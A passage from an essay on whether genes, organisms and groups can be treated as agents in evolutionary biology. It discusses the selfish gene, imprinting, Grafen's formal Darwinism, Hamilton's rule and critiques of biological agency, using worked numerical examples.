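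The gene that "chooses" here is hard to identify with a single copy, because the copy in the helpful squirrel gains nothing when copies in her nieces survive. In a 2012 paper, the Harvard evolutionary biologist David Haig addressed this by defining a "strategic gene" as a set of copies that includes those responsible for an effect and those that replicate more because of it. The copies in the squirrel and her nieces therefore belong to one strategic gene, spread over several bodies.

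### An allele that spreads by harming its carriers

Treating a gene as an agent is most useful when its interests differ from its carrier's. Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one of them to each offspring. If a parent has only one copy of an ordinary allele (a version of a gene), on average half of the offspring inherit it.

Now suppose that a rare allele reaches 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring, but reduces the carrier's fertility by 20 per cent. In a stable population, an individual leaves two surviving offspring on average. A carrier leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and 90 per cent of these inherit the allele, so the number of carriers grows each generation by a factor of

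2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44

An ordinary, harmless allele has a factor of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it stays equally common. An allele with a factor of 1.44 that starts in one animal in 10,000 is in about 38 in 10,000 after ten generations. In general, an allele that reduces its carriers' fertility by a fraction s and reaches a share k of their offspring spreads when 2k(1 − s) is greater than 1. If k is 0.9, the allele can reduce fertility by up to 44 per cent and still spread.

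The calculation assumes the allele is rare, so carriers almost always mate with non-carriers. If two copies do no more harm than one, the allele keeps spreading until every animal has it. By then it has no other allele to displace, and the whole population is 20 per cent less fertile than before.

This puts the carrier's other genes at a disadvantage. A gene on a different chromosome still reaches half of the offspring, so in a carrier's body its factor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Selection will therefore favour a variant of that gene that disables the harmful allele and restores the carrier's fertility. Biologists call this genomic conflict. One example is the *t* haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in house mice. It damages sperm that lack it, and males with one copy typically pass it to 90 per cent or more of their offspring. Many males with two copies are sterile or die before birth, which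 stops it from replacing the normal version.

We can't explain the spread of such an allele by asking what would be good for the mouse. This kind of conflict also violates unity of purpose, Okasha's condition that an organism's traits should serve one overall goal before we treat it as an agent. Still, the number 1.44 is calculated from rates of transmission and fertility, without any reference to wants. An instrumentalist can say that the idea of a selfish gene led us to the right calculation, and that the calculation itself explains the allele's spread.

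### Genes that depend on which parent they came from

Mammalian cells use both parents' copies of most genes, but in genomic imprinting they use only the mother's copy or only the father's. In mice, for example, the gene *Igf2* makes a growth factor and is active mainly in the copy from the father. The gene *Igf2r* makes a protein that removes this growth factor and is active mainly in the copy from the mother.

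Haig's explanation builds on the work of Robert Trivers, who argued in the 1970s that relatives have partly conflicting interests because they share only some of their genes. A foetus that takes more food from its mother leaves less for her other offspring. Each of them has a 50% chance of carrying any given gene that the foetus got from her. Any that have a different father from the foetus have almost no chance of carrying a rare gene that the foetus got from its father.

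Suppose that taking extra food raises the foetus's chance of survival by 0.1 and costs the mother 0.3 of a surviving offspring elsewhere. The balance for each gene is as follows:

- From the father, when the other offspring have different fathers: 0.1 − (0 × 0.3) = 0.1
- From the mother: 0.1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = −0.05

The father's gene does better if the foetus takes the food, while the mother's does better if the foetus doesn't. If all of the mother's offspring have the same father, each of them also has a 50% chance of carrying his gene. The balance is then −0.05 for both genes, and the conflict disappears.

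The two mouse genes fit this account. Mice that inherit a disabled *Igf2* from their father are born at about 60 per cent of normal weight, but those that inherit it from their mother are normal. The explanation also predicts that the conflict will be stronger in promiscuous species, where a female's offspring often have different fathers. Crosses between deer mice, which are promiscuous, and oldfield mice, which are monogamous, support this. The young are unusually large if the father is a deer mouse and unusually small if the mother is. This evidence is not conclusive, because hybrids can be abnormal for other reasons.

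Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, shows the usefulness of the gene's-eye view. If we asked only what is good for the foetus, we would have no reason to expect imprinting.

### Whether the metaphor misleads

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that genes have no motives and so can't be selfish or unselfish. She also thought that Dawkins had drawn conclusions about human nature from a figure of speech. He replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects, not by motives. This answers her first objection but not the second. A gene that is selfish in Dawkins's sense can make a squirrel help her sister, yet his book said that people are "born selfish". Scientific American's *Selfish Genes Also Must Cooperate* notes that in the thirtieth-anniversary edition Dawkins called the phrase misleading and asked readers to mentally delete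 the sentence.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made a broader criticism in 2009. He accepts that thinking of genes as agents with agendas can help biologists find ideas, but calls it a trap because people who start find it hard to stop. They come to look for a plot behind every outcome of evolution, a habit he calls "Darwinian paranoia", a term he takes from the biologist Richard Francis.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks the metaphor makes evolution wrongly appear to need something that persists. An agent has to last long enough to reach its goals, at least in the form of copies, so people who describe evolution as a contest between agents will look for something that lasts in this way. But selection can also act when each generation only resembles the last and nothing is copied exactly.

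Dennett replied in 2011 that he had expected examples of biologists whom this way of thinking had led astray, and had found none in Godfrey-Smith's book. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, sets out to supply them. His main case is a series of experiments by Paul Rainey and colleagues on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*:

1. The ancestral cells float separately in a beaker of broth.
2. Mutants appear that make a glue. They stick together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen.
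3. Further mutants appear in the mat that make no glue. They enjoy the oxygen without the cost, and as they multiply the mat falls apart.

Biologists call the cells that make no glue "cheats", and usually ask how a group can get rid of them. Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested instead that cheats might help the mat reproduce, because they can leave it and found new mats. In an experiment published in 2014, groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups from which the experimenters removed cheats. Veit finds the idea almost obvious in hindsight, and thinks the word "cheat" had made it hard to see. He cites the biologist Corina Tarnita, who recommends neutral terms such as "producers" and "non-producers".

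The example shows that a loaded word can lead biologists to overlook a good hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence against treating things as agents. A biologist who asked how the mat could get what it "wants" might have realized that it could use the cheats as seeds. Veit himself allows that the mistake may have been to call these cells cheats, not to think of them as agents. The case also concerns cells and groups of cells, so it doesn't show that asking what a gene wants has misled anyone. For imprinting, that question led to a successful prediction.

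Veit's argument from psychology is stronger. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers readily described the shapes as having intentions. Our sense that something has goals is therefore poor evidence that it does. Veit adds that talk of agents works when biologists have correctly identified what selection is acting on and how, but he doubts that it then offers much more than a neat summary.

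### Fifty years of The Selfish Gene

Oxford University Press published a fiftieth-anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* in June 2026 (Prospect, *Dawkins’s leap of faith*). Commentators disagree about how well the book has lasted. The Freethinker (2026) presented it as the culmination of a scientific revolution that began with Darwin. Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, calls it both a milestone and a millstone, and argues that Dawkins advanced its central message for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection.

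*For Dawkins, a Second Sour Publishing Anniversary* (2026), published by Science and Culture Today, an outlet sympathetic to intelligent design, quotes two of the more critical pieces. The historian Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that the book's determinism and the passivity of its organisms trouble him. Philip Ball wrote in *Scientific American* that to a developmental biologist a gene is a resource that cells use to build and maintain the organism, while to an evolutionary biologist it is "like a little agent". Dawkins has said that genes are also cooperative, and Ball asks what a metaphor can explain if its opposite works just as well.

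Ball's question can be answered with Dawkins's argument that selection favours each gene separately, according to how well it does alongside the other genes it is likely to meet. Most genes reach the next generation by the same route, through the body's offspring, so they do best by cooperating. The *t* haplotype does better than the rest by not cooperating. "Selfish" describes what selection favours in a gene, which for most genes results in cooperative behaviour. Someone who thought of genes only as cooperative would have no reason to expect the exceptions.

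The Church Times notes that Dawkins's genes are abstract. He treats them as things that can be counted across generations, whatever their molecular nature, and his theory could hold on a planet without DNA. This abstraction helps his argument about selection, but it makes it unlikely that a gene literally acts.

### Whether realism about organisms extends to genes

In Znews' excerpt, Dawkins says that the whole animal really is an agent, which strives for goals such as survival and reproduction. He describes genes instead as the causes of evolution. In another excerpt from the same book, Znews' *'Gene bất tử'*, he rejects Denis Noble's claim that organisms use genes and that genes are not active causes. He argues that natural selection could not work if differences between genes didn't cause differences between bodies. He is right about this, but a gene can be a cause without being an agent,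 just as a drug can lower someone's blood pressure without having a goal.

Whether people who think organisms really are agents must say the same of genes depends on their reasons. On Walsh's account, an agent has a repertoire of responses and uses whichever one serves its goal. The *t* haplotype has no such repertoire. Even if fair transmission began to produce more copies, each existing *t* haplotype would go on damaging sperm, and only selection over many generations could change this. A hare, by contrast, turns as soon as it finds its path blocked. Genes also fail to qualify on the organisational account, which requires an agent to maintain itself, because they rely on the cell to maintain and copy them.

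Someone who accepts organisms as agents only because the intentional stance predicts their behaviour has a harder time excluding genes. The stance also predicts which alleles will spread, with less work than tracking every birth and death. This makes the spread of alleles a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, and he accepts that result because he sees no principled line between literal and as-if agency. But this pattern lies in how populations of genes change over generations, whereas a hare's flexibility shows up within a single chase. One can accept both patterns as real and still say that only the hare is trying to do something.

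## The case that treating organisms as agents is a heuristic

Biologists can ask what an animal would choose if it were an agent without deciding whether it is one. In the Big Biology podcast interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha describes a female rat that kills her injured young. A biologist may say that she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This is meant to explain why the behaviour evolved, though it sounds like a claim about the rat's mind. Presumably, mothers that stopped feeding doomed young had more to give to healthy ones.

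This way of speaking also suggests what to look for. A mother rat that didn't want to waste resources would spare injured young that were likely to recover, and biologists can check whether real rats do this.

The heuristic can even help explain traits that aren't behaviour. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Wilson describes how a biologist might treat a cactus as an agent that wants to survive and grows spines as a strategy against the animals that eat it. The biologist can reason this way without believing that the cactus has a strategy in mind.

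### The organism as agent and selection as agent

Okasha distinguishes two types of agential thinking. In type 1, biologists treat something that has evolved, usually an organism, as an agent. In type 2, they treat natural selection itself as the agent. Darwin did this when he wrote that selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" variations and preserving the good ones, though he added that this was a metaphor. Okasha defends treating organisms as agents but distrusts treating selection as one.

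He points out that selection has no foresight or goal. If we picture it as a chooser, we expect it to pick the best variant and keep improving the population. This happens in the simplest case, where the environment is fixed and a variant's success doesn't depend on how common other variants are, but these conditions rarely hold in nature.

Suppose that animals meet in random pairs, and that each either helps its partner or doesn't. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1.2 and increases its partner's by 2. If every animal helps, each gains 0.8. But a non-helper always does 1.2 better than a helper with the same kind of partner, so non-helpers take over and no animal gains anything. If selection were an agent trying to make the population fitter, it would have failed. Yet each animal does what an agent would do to maximise its own offspring. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) emphasise in *Adaptation,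 Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that what is best for each individual and what is best for the population are separate questions.

Selection doesn't guarantee that organisms will look like agents that choose well. In some models, it makes gene frequencies cycle forever, and the population never settles into a state where its members do the best they can. Biologists who use the heuristic therefore need to know when selection will produce organisms that fit it.

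### Grafen's maximising agent

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has spent years on this question in his Formal Darwinism project. Darwin argued that a mechanical process of inheritance and reproduction could produce the appearance of design. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen (1999) represents the process by the mathematics of changing gene frequencies and the appearance of design by an individual that maximises something. Through the project, he tries to prove that the two are connected.

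Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, describes the individual's problem with three elements:

- φ is a phenotype the individual might have.
- Φ is the feasible set, which contains every phenotype that physics, physiology and the available information allow.
- f is the objective function, which gives each phenotype a number for how successful it is.

The optimisation problem is to find the φ in Φ that maximises f(φ). Its definition doesn't include genes or generations, and it doesn't imply that any real organism solves the problem.

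For the genes, Grafen uses an equation that George Price published in 1970:

w̄Δp = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the frequency of a gene within individual i, wᵢ is the individual's reproductive success, w̄ is the average success, and Δp is the change in the gene's frequency from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive if carriers of the gene tend to leave more offspring. The last term accounts for differences between the genes an individual has and the genes it passes on, and averages zero if transmission is fair.

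Suppose an asexual animal can lay small, medium or large eggs, which leave it with 3, 5 or 4 surviving offspring respectively. Medium is the best option in this feasible set. If half the population lays small eggs and half lays medium ones, the average number of surviving offspring is 4, and the covariance between that number and the gene for medium eggs is 0.5. The gene's frequency therefore rises by 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

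Grafen proves four links between the optimisation problem and the genes:

- If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, no gene frequency is expected to change, and no feasible mutant could spread. This is the population in which all lay medium eggs.
- If all individuals do equally well but could do better, no gene frequency is expected to change, but a better mutant could spread. This would happen if all laid small eggs.
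- If some individuals do better than others, the expected change in each gene's frequency depends on its covariance with success.
- If no gene frequency is expected to change and no feasible mutant could spread, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

The last link is the most striking, because it starts from facts about genes and ends with individuals that have solved an optimisation problem. But Okasha and Paternotte argue that the links don't justify the usual assumption of biologists who study behaviour, that selection will produce well-designed animals. That assumption requires a wide range of phenotypes for selection to act on. The links hold however few phenotypes are possible, so if development allowed only small eggs, small eggs would be optimal.

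Biologists also have to assume that genetics won't keep the best phenotype from taking over. Suppose a gene has two versions, and animals with one copy of each leave 10 offspring, while animals with two copies of the same version leave 9. With random mating, the two versions settle at equal frequencies, and half the animals still have two copies of the same version and leave fewer offspring than the others.

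Grafen avoids this apparent counterexample to his last link by requiring that no possible gene would change in frequency, including genes that no animal carries. A hypothetical gene found only in the more successful animals would spread, so the condition isn't met. Okasha and Paternotte call this reading slightly peculiar. It saves the theorem, but it also means a population can stop evolving, in the ordinary sense, without satisfying the theorem's condition.

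The links still help show exactly what biologists must assume. But the evidence that these assumptions usually hold has to come from nature, including the success of research that relies on them. Okasha likewise concludes in his book that the assumption of good design "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds".

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

Animals that help their relatives don't seem to be maximising their own offspring. Hamilton's rule states when a gene for helping will spread:

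rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. The squirrel that gives up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, because ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1. This agrees with the earlier calculation for her gene.

The squirrel behaves as if she valued her sister's offspring half as much as her own. Hamilton proposed that organisms will seem designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which weights effects on relatives by how closely related they are. This claim differs from Hamilton's rule, which gives only the condition for a gene to spread.

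In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) extends his four links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the objective function. He has to assume that the effects of different animals' actions simply add up, that success doesn't depend on how common each type is, and that all individuals face the same range of problems.

Grafen illustrates the last assumption with a hypothetical insect whose daughters found nests together. A female can either have two daughters of her own or raise her sister's total from two to four. Sisters in this species have a relatedness of ¾, so by helping she gives up 2 and gains ¾ × 2 = 1.5, and apparently she shouldn't help. But suppose that two daughters have a 10 per cent chance of founding a nest, while four have a 60 per cent chance. If we count nests instead of daughters, she gives up 0.1 and gains ¾ × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375, so she should help.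 A biologist who knew the species would probably see this, but a general formula that counts offspring would give the wrong answer.

### A game that strains the analogy

The assumption that effects add up is also easy to violate. Two animals that help each other may achieve more than the sum of what each does alone, as when it takes both to drive off a predator. Okasha and Martens (2016) examine this in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, using the helping game, where each animal gets a bonus d when both help.

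Let c = 1.2 and b = 2 as before, and let d = 0.5. The animals now tend to meet relatives, with r = 0.5. In this model, r is the chance that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper.

When helpers are rare, half of their partners are helpers and half are not. A helper with a helping partner gains 2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, and one with a non-helping partner loses 1.2. The average is

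0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.05

This equals r(b + d) − c. Non-helpers rarely meet a helper at this stage, so they get about 0, and helpers spread. Helpers' advantage grows to 0.3 as they become common, so eventually every animal helps.

Now suppose that each animal is an agent that wants to maximise its own payoff plus half of its partner's. If its partner doesn't help, helping lowers its own payoff by 1.2 and raises its partner's by 2, which it values at 1. The total it wants to maximise would fall by 0.2, so it won't help. Mutual refusal is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent has a reason to change its behaviour while the other refuses. Mutual helping is another, but the analogy gives no reason to expect it over mutual refusal, whereas selection always leads to helping.

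A payoff function that Grafen suggested in 1979 does match selection. Let V(i, j) be an animal's own payoff when it does i and its partner does j. The agent then maximises

U(i, j) = rV(i, i) + (1 − r)V(i, j)

It takes a weighted average of the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way and the payoff it gets given what its partner actually does. The table gives all the payoffs.

| Actor and partner | Own payoff | Own payoff plus half the partner's | Grafen's 1979 payoff |
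|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 1.3 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| Only the actor helps | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Only the partner helps | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with Grafen's payoff does better by helping, whether its partner helps (1.3 against 1) or not (0.05 against 0). Mutual helping is therefore the only equilibrium, which matches the outcome of selection.

The match also holds when selection produces a mixture of helpers and non-helpers. If helping costs 0.9 and joint helping reduces each animal's payoff by 0.15, with b and r unchanged, the population settles at one-third helpers. Agents with Grafen's payoff also help one-third of the time at the game's equilibrium, while agents that add half of their partner's payoff to their own help about 44 per cent of the time at theirs.

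These results don't quite refute Hamilton's claim, because Okasha and Martens don't use his exact definition of inclusive fitness. Hamilton counted only the effects that an animal causes. When two animals get a bonus because both helped, it is unclear how much of it each caused, so his definition is hard to apply.

We can also keep Hamilton's rule by redefining its terms. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* contrasts two ways of measuring costs and benefits. The first is based on what would happen if a single animal switched to helping. With c = 1.2 and b = 2, the rule then fails in our game, because helpers spread even though rb is less than c. The second uses the average effects of helping across the population, and the rule always holds under this definition. As helpers go from rare to universal, the average cost falls from about 1.03 to 0.87 and the average benefit rises from about 2.17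 to 2.33, so half the benefit always exceeds the cost.

*Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* similarly shows that any symmetric game can be turned into one in which effects add up, without changing how selection acts, but the payoffs then depend on how common each type is. This is acceptable in a rule about genes, but Okasha and Martens argue that it would make the analogy with an agent trivial. If an animal's goal can change whenever gene frequencies change, we can make almost any outcome look like something the animal wanted.

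### When the goal is not unique

When the bonus is zero, the gain from helping is rb − c under both payoff functions, whatever the partner does. Selection favours helping exactly when this gain is positive, so an animal that behaves as if it were maximising one function also behaves as if it were maximising the other.

But the two agents have very different motives. The agent that adds r times its partner's payoff to its own cares about its partner. The agent with Grafen's payoff cares only about itself, but acts as if its partner will copy it with probability r. We therefore can't use this kind of evidence to determine whether a squirrel that helps her sister is really generous. This doesn't matter if we use the agent only to work out what will evolve, but it is a good reason not to attribute the agent's motives to the squirrel.

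### How widely selection produces maximisers

Okasha and Martens use a very simple model, in which an infinite population of asexual organisms interacts in pairs and relatedness stays constant as the population evolves. They don't claim that Grafen's 1979 payoff will work in more realistic models. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that any quantity closely related to fitness is maximised when success depends on how common each type is. The helping game shows that such a quantity can exist, at least in a simple case.

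The conflict with inclusive fitness also disappears if evolution proceeds by small steps. Suppose that animals can help by different amounts, and that the bonus is proportional to the product of the two amounts. In our original game, a mutant that helps a tenth as much as a full helper loses 0.12 and gives its partner 0.2, but two such mutants get a bonus of only 0.005 each. A rare mutant's payoff falls by 0.0175 on average, so it doesn't spread. An agent that values its partner's payoff at half its own would also choose not to help by this amount. A rare mutant spreads among non-helpers only if it helps more than 80 per cent as much as a full helper. Inclusive fitness can therefore remain a good guide when mutations have small effects, even if those effects don't strictly add up.

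*Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (2015) also treats the question as one about games, because an animal's success usually depends on what others do. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, think it worth finding out when organisms can be regarded as maximising agents, because the analogy makes the living world simpler to understand. Paternotte (2020) compares Okasha and Martens' local approach, which looks for a suitable goal in each kind of situation, with attempts to derive a general goal from Hamilton's rule. The local approach is safer but gives up some of the heuristic's convenience, because a biologist who must solve the evolutionary model before identifying the goal already knows what will evolve.

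### Unity of purpose

Even if selection favours maximising behaviour, we can treat an organism as an agent only if it makes sense to ask what the organism as a whole is trying to do. Okasha therefore requires unity of purpose, which means that a thing's evolved traits should serve one overall goal.

Some flowering plants fail the condition in one respect. They grow stamens, the organs that make pollen, but genes in their mitochondria, which are small structures inside cells, stop the pollen from forming. These plants pass on mitochondria only through their seeds, so resources spent on pollen do not help mitochondrial genes spread. There is no good answer to whether the plant is trying to make pollen. Okasha compares it to a person with multiple personalities, whose behaviour is too divided for us to say what they believe or want.

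Biologists have found such conflicts in almost every group of organisms where they have looked. Okasha therefore treats unity of purpose as a matter of degree. He argues that the conflicts must stay local because too much conflict would leave no functioning organism.

Grafen's work helps explain why organisms have as much unity as they do. A man with three sons and one daughter has a reproductive success of four for most of his genes, because all his children can inherit them. It is one for genes on his X chromosome, which only daughters inherit from him, and three for genes on his Y chromosome, which only sons inherit. For the genes in his mitochondria it is zero, because children get their mitochondria from their mother. These groups of genes would give him different goals. Grafen thinks people act largely on the first goal because most of their genes share it. Building a complicated organ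 takes many genes, so a small group with its own goal can't achieve much.

Groups usually have less unity than single organisms. Birds in mixed-species flocks respond to each other's alarm calls and share an interest in avoiding predators, but they may compete for food. Each species also evolves separately, so selection has no obvious way to shape the flock as a whole. Okasha hesitates to call such a flock an agent, though he doesn't rule it out. Mating pairs cooperate too, but their interests only partly overlap. Colonies of ants or bees are better candidates for agency, because their members are often close relatives and work together much as the parts of a body do.

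Genes are harder to compare with organisms. Okasha says none of the four concepts of agent literally describes a gene, but it makes sense to ask what a gene "wants" when it conflicts with the rest of the genome. When genes cooperate, what is good for one is usually good for the organism, so we can explain the organism's traits by its apparent goal.

### Objections to unity of purpose

Wilson argues that the unity condition is either too strict or too loose. If a single trait that evolved for some other purpose destroyed an organism's unity, hardly any organisms would qualify. But if organisms can tolerate some disunity, it is unclear when we have to stop treating them as agents. We could say, for example, that a plant has decided to tolerate its mitochondria. Wilson notes that our ordinary understanding of human agency also allows for much inner conflict.

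He is right that the condition doesn't set a sharp boundary. But saying that the plant puts up with its mitochondria explains very little. Asking what a mitochondrial gene would gain tells us why the genes that stop pollen production are in the mitochondria, and leads us to expect that other genes will evolve that restore it. We can choose the level of description that explains more, even if neither is compulsory.

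Wilson's example is the red fire ant. Workers with a particular version of a gene kill queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell. One could treat the gene as an agent that eliminates its rivals. Wilson objects that whole ants detect and kill the queens, so we could treat the worker as the agent instead. This describes the attack but doesn't explain why workers attack these queens in particular. To explain that by the worker's goals, we would have to show that the killing benefits her other genes too.

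Wilson also complains that Okasha holds groups to a stricter standard than genes. Conflict among its members can disqualify a group, but a gene passes easily because its only purpose is to outcompete the alternative versions of itself. This objection is harder to answer. A gene has unity of purpose only in the trivial sense that it has no parts with competing evolutionary interests, and according to Wilson, Okasha also accepts in his book that genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexible behaviour. Unity of purpose can therefore explain why organisms are better candidates for agency than most groups, but it doesn't by itself explain why they are better candidates than genes.

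### From "useful" to "only useful"

The success of the heuristic may seem to imply that organisms are agents only figuratively. If selection explains why a rat behaves as if she wanted to save resources, her actual wants may seem unnecessary to explain her behavior.

The fact that treating organisms as agents helps explain adaptation is no evidence that they lack goals of their own, because the heuristic also works for people. We can explain why parents feed their children by treating the parents as agents trying to maximise inclusive fitness. Parents also actually want their children to eat. The evolutionary explanation is compatible with this desire and may well explain why parents have it.

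The heuristic's success does not show that organisms really are agents. Treating a cactus as an agent helps to explain its spines, though growing spines takes no decision. Even Grafen's theorems, which conclude that individuals act rationally, concern only what those individuals do. An animal that weighs every option and one that follows a fixed rule count as equally rational if they always do the same thing.

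The goals also differ. Under the heuristic, a hare's goal is to leave descendants. If a hare running from a fox has a goal of its own, that goal is more likely to be escape. Someone could deny that hares care about descendants and still believe that they try to escape.

Showing that talk of agency is useful but not true requires a separate argument about how organisms work. Okasha has one for the honeybee, whose nervous system he considers too simple for real wants. When a host of the podcast Big Biology pointed out that bees adjust their nest-building to suit conditions, he accepted that whether bees have real intentions is at some level an empirical question. He also said that if describing something as an agent were completely useless, that would be some evidence that the description was false.

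## The case that agency adds nothing to mechanism and selection

DiFrisco and Gawne think that describing organisms as agents is close to useless in biology. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), they argue that biologists can already explain everything the idea is meant to explain. They object to the idea that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. They do not object to the other senses in which economists and computer scientists use the word "agent".

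### Two kinds of goal-directedness

Their main argument is a dilemma:

1. Organisms tend towards some outcomes, such as finding food, and away from others.
2. People, and possibly other animals with complex brains such as primates, do this partly because they represent goals in their minds.
3. Other organisms do it because selection favoured mechanisms that led to these outcomes.
4. Goal-directedness is therefore either psychological, in which case few species have it, or it is adaptation.
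5. Nothing that yeasts, ferns and mammals have in common is left over for "biological agency" to name.

A defender of agency could look for an organism with no complex brain whose goals differ from those that selection would give it. DiFrisco and Gawne consider insects that lay their eggs on panes of glass and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. This does not help the insects reproduce, so it looks like a goal of their own. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that selection produced the behaviour before the environment changed, and that the insects respond to such surfaces only because the same cues led their ancestors to water.

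This explains the mistake well, but the example exposes a weakness in the dilemma. DiFrisco and Gawne write that goal-directedness is equivalent to adaptation. But the spines of a cactus are also an adaptation, and they don't pursue anything. An insect looking for a place to lay her eggs moves about, responds to what she finds and changes course. DiFrisco and Gawne could say that goal-directedness is adaptation that works by feedback, and parts of their paper suggest this. But then many organisms without complex brains do share a kind of goal-directedness, and someone who thinks agency arises from mechanisms can call that agency. The dilemma therefore works only against people who think agency is something more.

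Some defenders argue that minds evolved gradually, so bacteria must have a little of what people have. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly, only to a lesser degree. Ball agrees that some traits have no faint early version, and says it would be silly to call the first bacteria multicellular "in groups of 1". He denies that agency is one of these traits, because it has good definitions that don't require conscious deliberation. Eyes may be a better comparison than wings, because a light-sensitive spot does a small part of what an eye does, while a wingless animal can't fly at all. Neither comparison settles whether a bacterium does a small part of what a person does, because that depends on how the bacterium works.

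### Causes at higher levels

Sultan and her colleagues point out that what a part does often depends on the system it belongs to. They conclude that some explanations have to run from the system to its parts, unlike mechanistic explanations, which they think run from the parts to the system.

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that systems affect their parts but deny that this goes beyond mechanism. For example, the type of cell a stem cell becomes depends on signals from the tissue around it, so biologists explain the outcome by widening the mechanism to include that tissue. On this view, finding a mechanism means changing one thing, seeing what else changes, and working out how the parts interact. The thing changed can be a gene, a cell or the stiffness of a tissue.

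Nerve cells show how this works. Their membranes contain ion channels, which are proteins that let electrically charged atoms through:

1. A small rise in the voltage across the membrane opens some sodium channels.
2. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more of them.
3. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out through other channels, and the voltage falls again.

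The voltage across a cell's membrane is a property of the whole cell, yet it controls what individual proteins do. Philosophers call this downward causation. It is not mysterious, because physiologists can use electrodes to hold the voltage at a chosen level and measure how the ion channels respond. DiFrisco and Gawne ask what anyone would gain by saying that the voltage has agency.

Many people are drawn to agency because they reject the idea that genes control everything an organism does. The critics' most successful argument is that mechanists can reject that idea too.

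### Whether a whole organism can be a cause

Baedke (2025) reports that biologists in several fields again recognise the organism as an active cause of its own development and evolution. DiFrisco and Gawne think such claims are often impossible to test.

Suppose we want to know whether a yeast cell as a whole, or only some part of it, makes it divide. Removing a protein would change a part, and warming the cell would change one of its properties. We could destroy, move or squeeze the whole cell, but each of these would disturb many processes at once. No experiment can change the whole while leaving all of its parts as they were, so no experiment can show that the whole was responsible and the parts were not. Biologists often find that one part largely controls a process that seems to involve the whole organism. For example, a small cluster of nerve cells in the brain largely controls a mammal's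 daily rhythms.

Defenders of agency can answer this objection by naming a definite state of the whole organism, such as how well fed it is. Nobody can change the voltage across a membrane without moving ions, but DiFrisco and Gawne can still count the voltage as a cause because it is a definite quantity that an experimenter can set. The swimming bacterium that Potter and Mitchell describe is an example of such a state at work, because its response to food depends on the state of its metabolism. DiFrisco and Gawne would call this a mechanism too, but one in which a state of the organism helps determine what its parts do.

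The same argument would apply to people, since nobody can change a whole person without changing some of their parts. But DiFrisco and Gawne don't conclude that people aren't agents. In an example from the Quanta Magazine essay, we would say that you made your coffee this morning, not that your atoms or genes did.

Their argument does show that "the whole organism did it" is too vague to test until someone specifies which state of the organism made the difference.

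### A bacterium that switches between sugars

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but uses glucose first if it has both. The genes it needs to use lactose lie together in a stretch of DNA called the *lac* operon. A protein called the repressor sits on the DNA and blocks these genes, but comes off when lactose enters the cell. Another protein helps switch the genes on when glucose is scarce. The genes are therefore fully active only when there is lactose and little glucose.

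Someone who regards the bacterium as an agent could say that its goal is to feed itself and that it chooses lactose when its preferred sugar runs out. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call the cell multistable, meaning it can settle into more than one steady state.

The two states come from a feedback loop. One gene in the operon makes permease, a protein that brings lactose into the cell. More permease brings in more lactose, which keeps the repressor off the DNA, so the cell makes still more permease.

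A simple model with invented numbers shows what this does. Let x be the amount of permease in a cell, and suppose that glucose is scarce and there is a moderate amount of lactose outside. The cell loses permease at a rate x, and makes it at a rate

0.6 + 8.4x²/(20 + x²)

The first term is a slow leak that continues even when the repressor is in place. The second is the effect of the feedback.

| Permease (x) | Rate made | Rate lost | What happens |
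|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Rises |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.5 | Falls |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Balanced, but any nudge moves it away |
| 4 | 4.33 | 4 | Rises |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Stays the same |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Falls |

A cell that starts with less than 2 units of permease settles at 1, where the operon is nearly off, while one that starts with more than 2 settles at 6, where it is on. If lactose becomes more plentiful for a while, raising the 8.4 in the formula to 10, the lower steady state disappears and a cell that had 1 unit begins to make more. If the cell has passed 2 units by the time lactose returns to its earlier level, it continues to 6. Two genetically identical cells in the same broth can therefore end up in different states because they encountered different lactose levels earlier.

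The model explains why these cells differ using only rates of production and loss. It would be natural to say that the cells have made different choices, but the explanation does not require it.

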